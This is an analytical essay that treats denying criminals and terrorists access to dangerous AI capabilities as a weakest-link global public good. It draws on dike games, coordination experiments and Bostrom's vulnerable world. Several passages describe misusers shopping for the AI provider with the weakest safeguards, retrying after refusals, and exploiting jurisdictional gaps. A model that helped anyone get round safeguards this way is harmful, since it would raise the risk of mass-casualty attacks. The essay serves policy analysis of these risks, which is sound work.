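# Denying criminals and terrorists access to advanced AI as a weakest-link global public good

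## Public goods whose supply depends on the weakest contributor

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do skilled work in biology, chemistry and computing, some of which could help a person planning a pandemic or another mass attack. Governments and AI companies therefore try to keep the most dangerous abilities of these systems away from criminals and terrorists. But this protection depends on many separate companies and countries. A group that one careful company turns away can try a less careful one, perhaps abroad, and if the group then causes a pandemic, people will fall ill even in countries with strict controls. Everyone's safety may therefore depend on the least careful company or country. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link public good and have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly using sea walls, pests and infectious diseases as examples.

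In economics, a public good is a benefit, such as national defence, that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. A global public good benefits people everywhere. The eradication of smallpox, for example, protects children in every country, whether or not that country paid for vaccines. A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a government's authority, which here means mainly criminals and terrorists. A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor customers, refuse their requests and close their accounts. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its learned parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the other resources available to them, so a model gives no uplift if it provides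 only what they could find in a library book.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

The older theory of public goods assumes that contributions add up. If ten households share the cost of a street lamp, a pound from one counts as much as a pound from another, and the lamp still gets built if one household pays nothing and another pays double. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out, in the journal *Public Choice*, what happens when contributions combine in other ways. The total supply depends on the aggregation rule, which is the formula that converts the separate contributions into that total. In the notation used here, xᵢ is the contribution of person i, n is the number of people and G is the total supply. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates Hirshleifer's three rules with the walls of a city under attack.

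| Rule | Formula | The city's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | One wall, whose strength is the total labour of its builders |
| Weakest link | G = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | One wall of uneven height, which is only as good as its lowest point |
| Best shot | G = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Several walls, of which only the highest counts |

Research often follows the best-shot rule, since everyone can use an effective vaccine once one laboratory has found it. To illustrate the weakest-link rule, Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each islander owns a stretch of the coast and decides privately how high a dike to build there. If the sea rises above the lowest dike, it floods the whole island, including the land of those who built higher dikes.

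### The minimum game

Suppose that each unit of height on the island's lowest dike is worth b to every islander, and that each islander pays c for every unit of height on her own dike. Then

payoff to islander i = b × min(x₁, …, xₙ) − c × xᵢ, with b greater than c and c greater than zero.

Consider one islander, and let m be the height of the lowest dike among her neighbours'. As long as her own dike is lower than m, its height determines whether the island floods. Each extra unit of height brings her b and costs her c, and since b is greater than c, she builds it. Once her dike reaches m, a further unit still costs her c but brings her nothing, because the sea will come in over a neighbour's dike. Her best choice is therefore to build to exactly m. With b = 2, c = 1 and m = 5, she nets 5 by building to 5, and only 4 by building to either 4 or 6.

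Everyone on the island is in the same position, so everyone wants to match the lowest of the others. Any common height is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only her own choice. If all the dikes stand at 7, nobody gains by building to 8 or stopping at 6. The same is true if they all stand at 3, or if nobody has built anything. Unequal heights are never an equilibrium, because the owner of a dike above the minimum could save money by lowering it. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) proves the result for the more realistic case in which each extra unit of protection is worth less than the last. Each player then has a preferred level, the one she would choose if her contribution alone fixed the supply. Every equal level from zero up to the smallest of these preferred levels is an equilibrium, and all the players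 are better off at a higher one.

An islander on Anarchia who is certain that the others will build high wants to build high too, because a low dike would flood her own land. She builds low only if she doubts the others. Economists call this kind of collective failure an assurance problem. It differs from free riding, which occurs under the sum rule. With b = 0.5, c = 1 and ten players, a unit of contribution costs its giver 1 and returns 0.5 to each of the ten, so it is worth 5 to the group but leaves the giver 0.5 worse off. Each player therefore does best by giving nothing, even when certain that the others will contribute.

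Building to the next height always costs an islander c, but brings her a benefit of b only if every other islander builds at least that high. The step is worthwhile only if she thinks the probability of that is above c/b, which is one half when b is twice c. In that case, if she has a single neighbour, she must think he is slightly more likely than not to build that high. If her neighbours decide independently, she must be about 79% sure of each when there are three, and about 95% sure of each when there are fourteen. If she is only 90% sure of each of the fourteen, the chance that they all build that high is 23%.

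Hirshleifer nevertheless expected the islanders to build high dikes. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), an economics blog post, gives the reasoning and calls it too optimistic. If everyone else builds a high dike, each islander can avoid a flood by building one too, and since they all prefer this outcome, it seems natural that they would settle on it. But this reasoning assumes that each islander expects the others to build. If they expect one islander not to, the same logic leads nobody to build a dike.

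### One player with too little to gain

So far every islander has gained from the common protection. Now let one of them value it less. Take ten islanders who can build up to a height of 10, with b = 2 and c = 1 for nine of them. The tenth has a boat and some land on a hill, and for her b is only 0.5. Even when her own dike is the lowest, an extra unit costs her 1 and brings her half of that, so she builds nothing, whatever she expects of the others. The lowest dike on the island is now zero. The other nine know it, and their best reply is to build nothing either. Each of them forgoes the 10 that the fully protected island would have been worth to her, or 90 between them, because of a neighbour who would have lost 5 by joining in. (That gap is the economic case for paying weak contributors to do more.)

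When one owner has no reason to build, even complete trust among the other nine does not help. In the assurance problem, everyone building is an equilibrium that is hard to reach because the owners doubt one another, and a promise or a meeting might be enough to reach it. With this owner, everyone building is no longer an equilibrium, so somebody has to change the owner's costs or benefits.

Smaller differences cause a milder form of the same problem. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, describes a square island with two owners, one more nervous about the sea than the other. The calmer owner builds a low dike. The nervous owner would prefer a higher one but matches it, because any extra height would be wasted. If the calmer owner's willingness to pay falls below the cost of the first unit, neither owner builds.

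Brooks tells this story to object to it. Nothing on Anarchia prevents the nervous owner from building a dike around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. On the square island, he would need three sides of dike instead of the two that would be enough with a cooperative neighbour. This costs more but works whatever the neighbour does, so Brooks concludes that the most famous example of a weakest-link good is a poor one. The objection does not change the mathematics of the minimum game, but it shows that the minimum rule holds only where people cannot buy separate protection. Where they can, a weak neighbour makes safety more expensive but does not determine how safe they are.

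The damage also need not reach everybody. *Flooding and the weak link game* was prompted by the sight of landowners clearing debris from a stream during heavy rain. A blockage on one person's land floods those upstream and spares those below, so the harm from a careless owner depends on where the others live. This version of the game still has both the good and the bad equilibrium.

The islanders may also not know who the reluctant owner is. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study a weakest-link good whose contributors each know only their own costs. They find several equilibria, as in the simpler game, but in their model even the best of these is inefficient. A contributor whose partner might have high costs has a reason to contribute a little less, even when everyone expects the others to play the best equilibrium.

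### What people do in the laboratory

The theory allows every outcome from full protection to none, so only evidence can settle which one people reach. Harrison and Hirshleifer ran an early test in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (1987; journal version 1989). People played under all three aggregation rules, contributing either one after another or simultaneously by sealed bid. Results from the sequential games strongly supported the theory's predictions, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. With sealed bids, players made only partial progress towards the ideal.

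The sequential result is only somewhat encouraging, because taking turns removes most of the doubt about what the other player will do. As Varian shows, a first mover who knows that the second will match her has no reason to start low, so only the best of the many equilibria remains. The games also had only two players, so each had just one other person to worry about.

Larger groups did much worse. The central experiment is van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. The fullest account of the design outside the original is Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. The subjects were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16. In every round each of them chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking, and then learned the lowest effort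 in the group. Each round paid a student

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort).

This is the dike game with b equal to twice c, plus a fixed sum to keep the payments above zero. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. Over a two-hour session, a student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30, which was enough to matter to a student at the time.

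The experimenters then varied the cost of effort and the size of the group, using the same pool of students in sequence.

| Who played together | Cost per unit of effort | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The whole group of 14–16 | $0.10 | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| The whole group again | zero | 84% chose the highest effort at once, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round |
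| The whole group again | $0.10 | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs, with a new partner each round | $0.10 | Choices drifted without a clear trend |
| Pairs, with the same partner throughout | $0.10 | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |

When effort was free and a high choice could not lose them money, almost all the students made one, so they clearly understood the game. They chose low numbers in the other rounds because effort cost money and a single low choice by anyone would waste it. When the cost returned, after five rounds in which nearly everyone had chosen 7, the groups still fell to the lowest choices, and faster than they had the first time. The students who reached the highest choice in fixed pairs came from the same pool and had already played in a large group that collapsed.

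Group size alone does not explain the collapse. In a companion experiment that Crawford also describes, groups of nine played for payoffs that depended on the median effort, which one careless player can hardly change. Nearly all of these groups converged within five or ten rounds on the median from their first round, whether it was high or low. In groups under the minimum rule, effort fell from wherever it began.

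Crawford explains the difference with a reduced version of the game, modelled on the stag hunt that Jean-Jacques Rousseau described in 1755, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep at it. Players choose an effort of 1 or 2, and each receives twice the lowest effort chosen, minus her own. Everyone gets 2 if all choose 2, anyone who chooses 1 gets 1, and a player who chooses 2 when somebody else has chosen 1 gets nothing. If the players meet in random pairs drawn from a large population, high effort has the better average payoff as long as fewer than half the population choose low, so a population that starts out mostly cooperative can stay that way despite a fair number of lapses. If the whole population plays a single game together, the payoff to high effort drops from 2 to 0 as soon as one person chooses low. The good equilibrium still exists, but any single lapse moves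 the group away from it, and players who adjust to what they have just seen will not return to it.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed this, and coordination breaks down in surprisingly small groups. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) surveys the earlier work and reports that groups of two, and generally groups of three, coordinate well, while contributions in larger groups typically fall fast to the minimum. There are exceptions. In a 2009 experiment by Bortolotti, Devetag and Ortmann, subjects did actual work instead of picking numbers and kept up higher effort. In *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011), groups of three competed for a prize that one member of each group valued more than the other two did. These strong players made most of the effort under the best-shot rule while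 the weak ones rode free, but under the weakest-link rule there was almost no free riding and all three made similar efforts, at about the level of the best equilibrium. That result is consistent with the earlier findings on groups of three, though the rivalry between groups may also have helped.

It is less certain what can rescue a larger group. According to Cartwright and colleagues, researchers have had some success with letting players talk beforehand, temporarily raising the reward for coordinating, and letting people choose whether to join the game. Their own experiment tested leadership in groups of four. One player, either a volunteer or someone picked at random, chose publicly before the other three. In a significant number of groups, the leader chose high, the rest followed and the group did well. But efficiency stayed low in most groups, and it made no difference whether the leader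 had volunteered. Cartwright and colleagues attribute the failures more to the leaders than to the followers.

These numbers are not a direct guide to how companies or governments would behave, because the students played for small sums and could not talk, sign agreements or punish anyone. Still, groups of about fifteen failed even though they had every advantage the theory requires: identical payoffs, full information about the rules, and a best outcome that all of them preferred.

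### When the extra contributions still count for something

The supply of a public good rarely depends on the smallest contribution alone. A country that vaccinates its cattle more thoroughly than its neighbours will still lose some animals to disease from across the border, but fewer than it would have otherwise. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, follow the economist Richard Cornes in calling such goods "weaker-link". An increase in the smallest contribution does the most good, an increase in the next smallest does somewhat less, and so on. Their examples include pest eradication, protection against computer viruses on a network, the containment of pollution, and the enforcement of treaties against smuggling.

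Cornes and Hartley write the whole family of rules as one formula with an adjustable exponent. In its simplest version it reads

G = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is 1, G is the sum of the contributions. As ρ falls further below zero, low contributions carry more weight, and in the limit G equals the smallest contribution. For example, if ρ is −1 and two contributors give 4 and 1, G is 0.8. Raising the low contribution to 2 increases G to 1.33, while raising the high contribution to 5 increases it only to 0.83.

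One might hope that this softer rule would be kinder than the strict one, since effort above the minimum no longer goes to waste. It can turn out the other way. Arce and Sandler work through two small games in which each of two players contributes 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. Both games are of the weaker-link type. They differ in how much a lone contribution achieves and in how fast the returns diminish after that. The table gives the net payoffs to the two players, in order. (Swapping the players' contributions swaps their payoffs.)

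| Units contributed | Payoffs when returns diminish slowly | Payoffs when returns diminish quickly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 3 |
| 1 and 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 0 | −1, 3 | −0.5, 3.5 |
| 2 and 1 | 2, 4 | 2.5, 4.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

With slowly diminishing returns, the game has seven equilibria. Three are the matching outcomes from Anarchia, including the best one, in which both players give 2. In the other four, one player gives a unit more than the other and has no reason to stop, because the last unit returns exactly what the player gives up for it. With quickly diminishing returns, none of the matching outcomes is an equilibrium. A player whose partner gives 2 does better by giving 1, for a payoff of 4.5 instead of 4, and cooperation then breaks down. The game has only two equilibria, in which one player gives a single unit and the other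 gives nothing. Game theorists call this structure Chicken, after the contest in which each driver hopes that the other will swerve first. Both players would be better off if both gave 2, but neither can be relied on to do so, because each now gains by free riding.

Cornes and Hartley reach a similar conclusion from their formula. When ρ is below 1, and under ordinary assumptions about preferences, there is only one equilibrium, whereas the strict minimum allows a long range of them. But the supply in that equilibrium is disappointingly low. In one of their examples, people split an income between private spending and the public good, and each person's satisfaction is their private spending multiplied by the supply of the public good. If everyone has an income of 100, each person contributes 50 in the best equilibrium under the strict minimum rule. Under a rule arbitrarily close to the minimum,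 but not equal to it, two people contribute about 33 each, and ten people about 9 each. They contribute less because, when all contributions are equal, an extra unit from one of n people raises the supply by only about 1/n of a unit, while that person pays for the whole unit.

What a treaty needs to do depends on whether the good is strictly weakest-link or only close to it. If it is strictly weakest-link, no member gains by doing less than the others, so a treaty that merely reassures members that the others will do their part would be enough. If it is only close, some members may prefer to leave the work to the others even when they are sure the others will do it, and such a treaty might achieve little.

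### Contributors with different costs and benefits

The islanders in most of these models are interchangeable, which the owners of real systems are not. Varian had in mind the programmers and administrators who jointly keep a computer system running, and built the differences between them into the model. Agent i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. The system works with a probability P, which rises with the combined effort at a diminishing rate, so that the agent's expected payoff is

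P(combined effort) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ,

where the combined effort is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the individual efforts. Under the sum rule the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others ride free. Under the weakest-link rule the agent with the lowest ratio decides how reliable the system is. This holds even if the agents manage to reach the best equilibrium open to them.

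The loss from letting agents choose their own effort can be large. Suppose ten agents each gain 1 from a working system, which works with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the lowest effort any of them supplies. Effort costs nine of the agents 0.1 per unit and the tenth 0.5. Varian shows that when benefits are equal, the best outcome for the group depends on the average cost, here 0.14, which gives a system that works 86% of the time. When the agents choose for themselves, the outcome depends on the highest cost, and the system works at most half the time. If the tenth agent's cost were also 0.1, that maximum would be 90%.

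Weakest-link systems also become less reliable as they grow in Varian's model, but for a different reason than in the laboratory. If agents are drawn at random from a varied population, a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs. Under the sum rule, larger systems become more reliable because they are more likely to include someone very capable. When agents are identical, Varian finds that group size makes no difference, because in the best equilibrium they choose exactly the effort that is best for the group. The Texas students had identical payoffs, but larger groups still did much worse because the students lacked confidence in one another. A large and varied group faces both the risk of a high-cost member and this lack of confidence.

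Varian also asks which legal rule would lead the agents to make the right level of effort. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm whenever the system fails, however careful it was. That can work under the sum rule, where only the agent who can prevent failure at the lowest cost needs to be liable, and the compensated party can stop trying without doing harm. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's effort is necessary, but a party that expects full compensation has no reason to make any. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, under which the court sets a standard of due care and only a party that falls short of it has to pay. Each agent's best choice is then to meet the standard, provided that the others do. The equilibria with less effort remain, but publishing the standard lets each agent know what effort to expect from the others, which the islanders of Anarchia did not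 know.

Unlike the sea, an attacker may look for the lowest dike. In a last variation, Varian sets one defender against one attacker and lets the chance of failure depend on the difference between their efforts. The outcome depends on each side's ratio of the cost of effort to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If it is higher, the defender has to make the greatest effort he can, and the attacker keeps trying. An attacker who could choose among several defenders would presumably start with the one whose ratio is highest.

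## How the misuse of AI becomes a weakest-link problem

A person who wants an AI system's help with a biological weapon can choose which of many defenders to try to get past. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. Cloud firms rent out the computers on which other people run models, and can check who is renting and why. Governments write the rules for both and pursue the people whom companies report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes a mismatch in which private firms and open research communities build many of the most advanced systems, while governments remain mainly responsible for managing the risk to national security. Firms may put performance, market share or speed first, and open-source communities often care most about making models accessible.

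The misuser need not steal anything. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an association of leading developers, is concerned with malicious people who have legitimate access to a model, as any customer does. Let sⱼ be the share of serious attempts that supplier j stops. If misusers were spread across suppliers at random, the world's protection would be the average of these shares. But a misuser who can choose goes where the share is lowest, so that

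protection against a free chooser = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

AI misuse follows the rule of Hirshleifer's island, where water gets in at the lowest dike, except that a misuser has to search for the weak point. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so the security of the whole field depends heavily on the weakest advanced models within reach. It estimated that the cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold across four leading models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), which compares companies' safety practices, had already found that even the best performers lacked concrete safeguards and that the rest were far behind on basic transparency and governance.

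States affect the formula through the suppliers they regulate. A strict state can raise the minimum among suppliers on its own territory, but a misuser with an internet connection can turn to a supplier elsewhere, so the global figure is the lowest of the national minimums. The strict state also cannot protect itself by walling off its territory, as Brooks's nervous landowner did. It could block foreign AI services at home, but a pandemic started abroad with the help of a foreign model would still reach it.

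### An illustration with ten providers

In a hypothetical example, ten providers offer equally capable models. Nine stop 99% of serious attempts at misuse, and the tenth stops 50%.

| Situation | Average share stopped | Share stopped when the misuser picks the weakest provider |
|---|---|---|
| Nine providers at 99%, one at 50% | 94.1% | 50% |
| The nine improve to 99.9% | 94.9% | 50% |
| The tenth improves to 60% instead | 95.1% | 60% |
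| The tenth improves to 99% instead | 99% | 99% |

In the second row, nine companies have cut their failures by a factor of ten, possibly at great expense, but a misuser who uses the tenth provider faces the same odds as before. A modest improvement at the tenth lowers the average failure rate more and also helps against a misuser who chooses which provider to use.

Not every misuser will look for the weakest provider. If a fifth of them do and the others use whichever provider comes to hand, the providers together stop about 85% of attempts. Of the fifteen or so attempts in every hundred that get through, ten come from the minority who looked. The nine good providers therefore protect against careless or impulsive misusers but do little against determined ones, who are presumably more dangerous.

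The 50% figure overstates how much protection the tenth provider gives if people can try again. When each attempt is independent and carries no penalty, the provider stops three attempts in a row only one time in eight. A refusal protects much better if it also leads the provider to close the account or report the customer.

### Safety arbitrage

Safety arbitrage means seeking out the least restrictive AI system or jurisdiction to avoid controls elsewhere. The person doing it may be a terrorist, but could also be a legitimate researcher who is tired of being refused.

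Developers can also move to escape rules, but their behaviour is distinct from that of misusers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a warning from OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The paper criticises the belief that countries must give up safety rules to stay competitive, and calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. Strict rules in one country may create the weak supplier that misusers are looking for in another, but only if developers relocate. Misusers can practise safety arbitrage whether or not developers move, because all they need is an existing difference between suppliers.

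An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, compares the prospect to money laundering. Global finance lets criminals and the very rich evade enforcement by moving their money between countries, and a global technology sector could offer endless similar opportunities. The comparison fits hosted models well, since a customer can reach a foreign one as easily as a domestic one. It fits open-weight models less well, because a launderer still depends on a bank that the authorities might press to cooperate, while someone who has downloaded a model no longer depends on its developer.

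Events in 2026 showed how quickly an alternative can appear. In June, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A few weeks later, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, whose weights it subsequently made public. This shows that a government can control one supplier but have no say over another, though it does not establish that anyone switched to Kimi K3 or that Kimi K3 could do everything the withdrawn models could.

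### When the minimum rule applies

The minimum rule describes AI misuse only if four conditions hold. The supplier with the weakest safeguards must have a model above the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could add materially to a serious harm. Misusers must be able to find that model, and they must be able to use it in place of the others. Finally, a single successful misuse must be enough to harm the whole world.

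**Capability.** A careless supplier adds little to the danger if its model is weak. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) builds this into its method for deciding whether a model is safe to release. A developer can make an "inability safety case", a structured argument, backed by tests, that the model is not capable enough to cause severe harm. The developer has to argue from the model's safeguards instead only if the model has dangerous capabilities. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* similarly treats a model's capability as the upper limit on the uplift it could give, and its guardrails and disposition as what determines how much of that uplift it does give.

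A misuser would therefore weigh usefulness against the chance of refusal. If uⱼ is the uplift that supplier j's model could give, the most attractive supplier is the one with the largest value of

(1 − sⱼ) × uⱼ.

In the ten-provider example, each careful provider scores 0.01 if its uplift is set at 1. The careless one scores half its own uplift, so by this formula it remains the better choice for an attacker until its model is less than a fiftieth as useful as the others. But uplift varies smoothly in the formula, and half of a workable plan may be worth nothing. If so, a model just below the threshold for a workable plan adds no danger, however lax its provider is, and the minimum should be taken only over providers whose models are above that threshold.

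The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk a system adds beyond alternatives such as an internet search. A search engine is in effect another supplier, and where it already provides everything the misuser needs, u is zero for every model and no AI company's safeguards make any difference.

When only one company has a model above the threshold, the world's protection is whatever that company provides. The minimum rule begins to apply when a second such model appears, and the delay between the two is itself a form of protection. Later models may be imperfect substitutes, for example because they need expensive hardware or more skill to operate. Some misusers will then be unable to switch, and the good becomes "weaker-link" in Cornes's sense, so extra effort by careful suppliers still improves protection. Open weights have the opposite effect. As the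 *International AI Safety Report* points out, there is no practical way to roll back access to a published model if a dangerous capability is discovered later. A careless hosted provider can improve its safeguards, but a published model above the threshold may keep the minimum low for as long as it remains useful.

Misusers who cannot tell which AI suppliers have weaker safeguards must choose more or less at random, so they can expect to face safeguards of average strength. Even experts currently struggle to compare safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether developers' safeguards are effective or how they compare across models. But misusers can learn from being refused, even without a scientific ranking.

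How much he learns depends on how risky each refusal is for him. If he tries the ten providers in random order, and each refusal carries a 20% chance of leading to his arrest, he reaches the weak provider before being arrested about 45% of the time, ignoring the 1% of attempts that the careful providers miss. The weak provider helps him in half of those cases, so his chance of success is 22%, compared with 50% if he had known where to go. If the chance of arrest is 40%, his chance of success falls to 12%. The nine careful providers then contribute a good deal by reporting him rather than by refusing him, but only if somebody acts on the reports.

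A public ranking such as FAR.AI's helps misusers find weak suppliers faster. But governments and customers can also use it to decide which companies to press, and each company can see whether its rivals are doing their part, which Hirshleifer's islanders could not. Misusers can find weak suppliers by trial and error anyway, and governments have few other ways to compare suppliers, so publication probably does more good than harm, at least when the ranking leaves out the methods that succeeded in the tests.

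The minimum rule describes a single determined misuser's odds of success. Whether those odds decide everyone's safety depends on how much harm one success can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this question for technology in general in his "vulnerable world" argument.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, there is no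 reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

The motives include those of a small group that Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. A "Type-1" vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that this group's actions make devastation extremely likely. Bostrom illustrates it with an alternative history in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He then supposes that a semi-skilled team of five would have to work for a year to make one small nuclear device. Terrorism would be a greater threat in that world, but most cities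 would probably survive. If the same effort produced a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. The total damage in the nuclear case depends on how many teams succeed, whereas one success is enough for catastrophe in the biological case.

When harms add up, as with most fraud, halving the number of successful misusers roughly halves the damage, so the average quality of safeguards is a reasonable measure of protection. When one success is enough to cause the full harm, protection depends on the chance that nobody succeeds. If twenty groups each have an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 18%. With a hundred groups, it is 63%.

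For similar reasons, Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of ill-intentioned people would help much, and estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might remove only 5% or 10% of the Type-1 risk. Nobody knows how destructive the next dangerous technology will be, so causing devastation with it might take one misuser or many thousands. Bostrom suggests spreading the probability about evenly over the powers of ten. Halving a number moves it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is a tenth of a range covering three powers and a twentieth of a range covering six. He also argues that one actor who decides to be more careful "would do basically nothing" about a Type-1 vulnerability. The nine providers in the example are in that position whenever they improve without the tenth.

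Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, written before Bostrom's paper appeared in a journal, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making it easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and warns against relying too much on governance. The weakest-link model of AI misuse does not depend on the full hypothesis, since a pandemic could be far below Bostrom's threshold and still kill people in every country. But the model does require that a single misuse could cause harm on a global scale. The less plausible this is for a given kind of misuse, the less the weakest supplier matters compared with the average one.

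### Who is responsible for the minimum

Suppliers' interests in preventing misuse partly agree and partly conflict. *Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) reviews the research on AI problems whose outcome depends on several actors. De Neufville's summary separates cases in which individual and collective interests mostly align, such as agreeing on a common technical platform, from those in which they diverge, such as a race in which each developer gains by cutting corners. It also distinguishes cases by how far the good is a public one and whether the outcome depends mainly on one actor or on many. Protection from an AI-assisted pandemic involves both aligned and diverging interests. No company wants its model to have helped cause a pandemic, but checking customers costs money and drives some of them away, and a company in a race may feel that it cannot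 accept the delay.

A company also has a private reason to be stricter than its weakest competitor, since blame and lawsuits will fall mostly on the supplier whose model the attacker used. This motive produces better safeguards, but part of their effect is to send misusers to other suppliers, as a burglar alarm may send a thief to the neighbours. The careful company therefore gains more than the world does. If the weakest supplier improved its safeguards, everyone would be safer, but that supplier would receive only a small part of the benefit.

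According to de Neufville and Baum, the literature offers government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community concerned as types of solution, and no single type is likely to solve every problem. Under the minimum rule, all three have trouble with a supplier that stays outside the system, and combining them helps only if the combination reaches that supplier. A regulator's authority mostly ends at the border, a voluntary code binds only the companies that sign it, and if nine buyers in ten insist on safe suppliers, the tenth may be enough to keep an unsafe one in business.

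In March 2025, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues applied the three aggregation rules to AI safety in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They treat the joint development of safety assessment standards as an aggregate-effort good, and compare it with the control of ozone-depleting gases, which needed both the producing and the consuming countries. Broad participation is needed partly to prevent "regulatory flight", their term for developers moving to places with lighter rules. They treat basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI as weakest-link goods. They compare these with disease surveillance, since an outbreak in one unwatched place can spread to all the others. Their example of a best-shot good is advances in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended.

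The classification is brief and covers accidents as well as misuse, and Blomquist and colleagues do not work out when the weakest-link case holds. More importantly, they warn that calling safety a global public good could dilute the responsibility of the leading AI companies and states by spreading it over everyone. People often, and reasonably, hold these actors responsible for safety, which gives them a clear moral reason to act. The label could also discourage companies from investing in safety research if others expect them to pay for it and share the results. Poorer countries may object as well, since most of the risks may originate in a handful of countries while safety requirements could slow development everywhere. Climate negotiators answered a similar objection with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

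The minimum rule could make the dilution worse. A leading developer might point to a laxer rival and argue that its own safeguards change nothing. In the ten-provider example, this is correct for a misuser who already knows the tenth provider, but it is wrong while the leader is alone above the capability threshold, because the leader is then also the weakest provider. Developers usually cross a new threshold one at a time, so the leading companies bear all the responsibility for the most dangerous abilities when these are new. They also influence what happens next. Every weakness that FAR.AI found in the less secure models belonged to a known class of attack that other developers were already using defences against, so the laggards could copy much of what they lack.

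Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members gain so much from a public good that they will provide it whatever others do. A rich country could fund a best-shot good, such as a new verification method, by itself. With a weakest-link good, the contribution that is lacking is someone else's, so the country has to spend its money or influence on changing what others contribute.

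### Barriers that an attacker must pass one after another

Ten AI providers stand side by side, and a misuser needs to get past only one of them. Other defences stand in a row. Someone who has obtained dangerous advice may still need materials, equipment and time without being noticed, and can fail at any of these stages. If stage k stops a share sₖ of those who reach it, and the stages fail independently, then

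chance of passing every stage = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ).

Suppose one defence stops 50% of attempts and another stops 99%. If they belong to different AI providers and the attacker can choose between them, he can pick the weaker one and is stopped only half the time. If he must pass both, the strong defence makes up for the weak one, and he is stopped 99.5% of the time. In that case, improving either defence helps. Raising the stronger one to 99.9% cuts his chance of passing both from 0.5% to 0.05%, but makes no difference if he can choose the weaker one.

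In practice, most stages have competing suppliers, so the two rules combine. The attacker looks for the weakest supplier at each stage. If the weakest AI provider stops 50% of attempts and the weakest seller of a necessary material stops 80%, the attacker gets through both 10% of the time. More careful AI providers and sellers who stop 99% of attempts do not change this figure.

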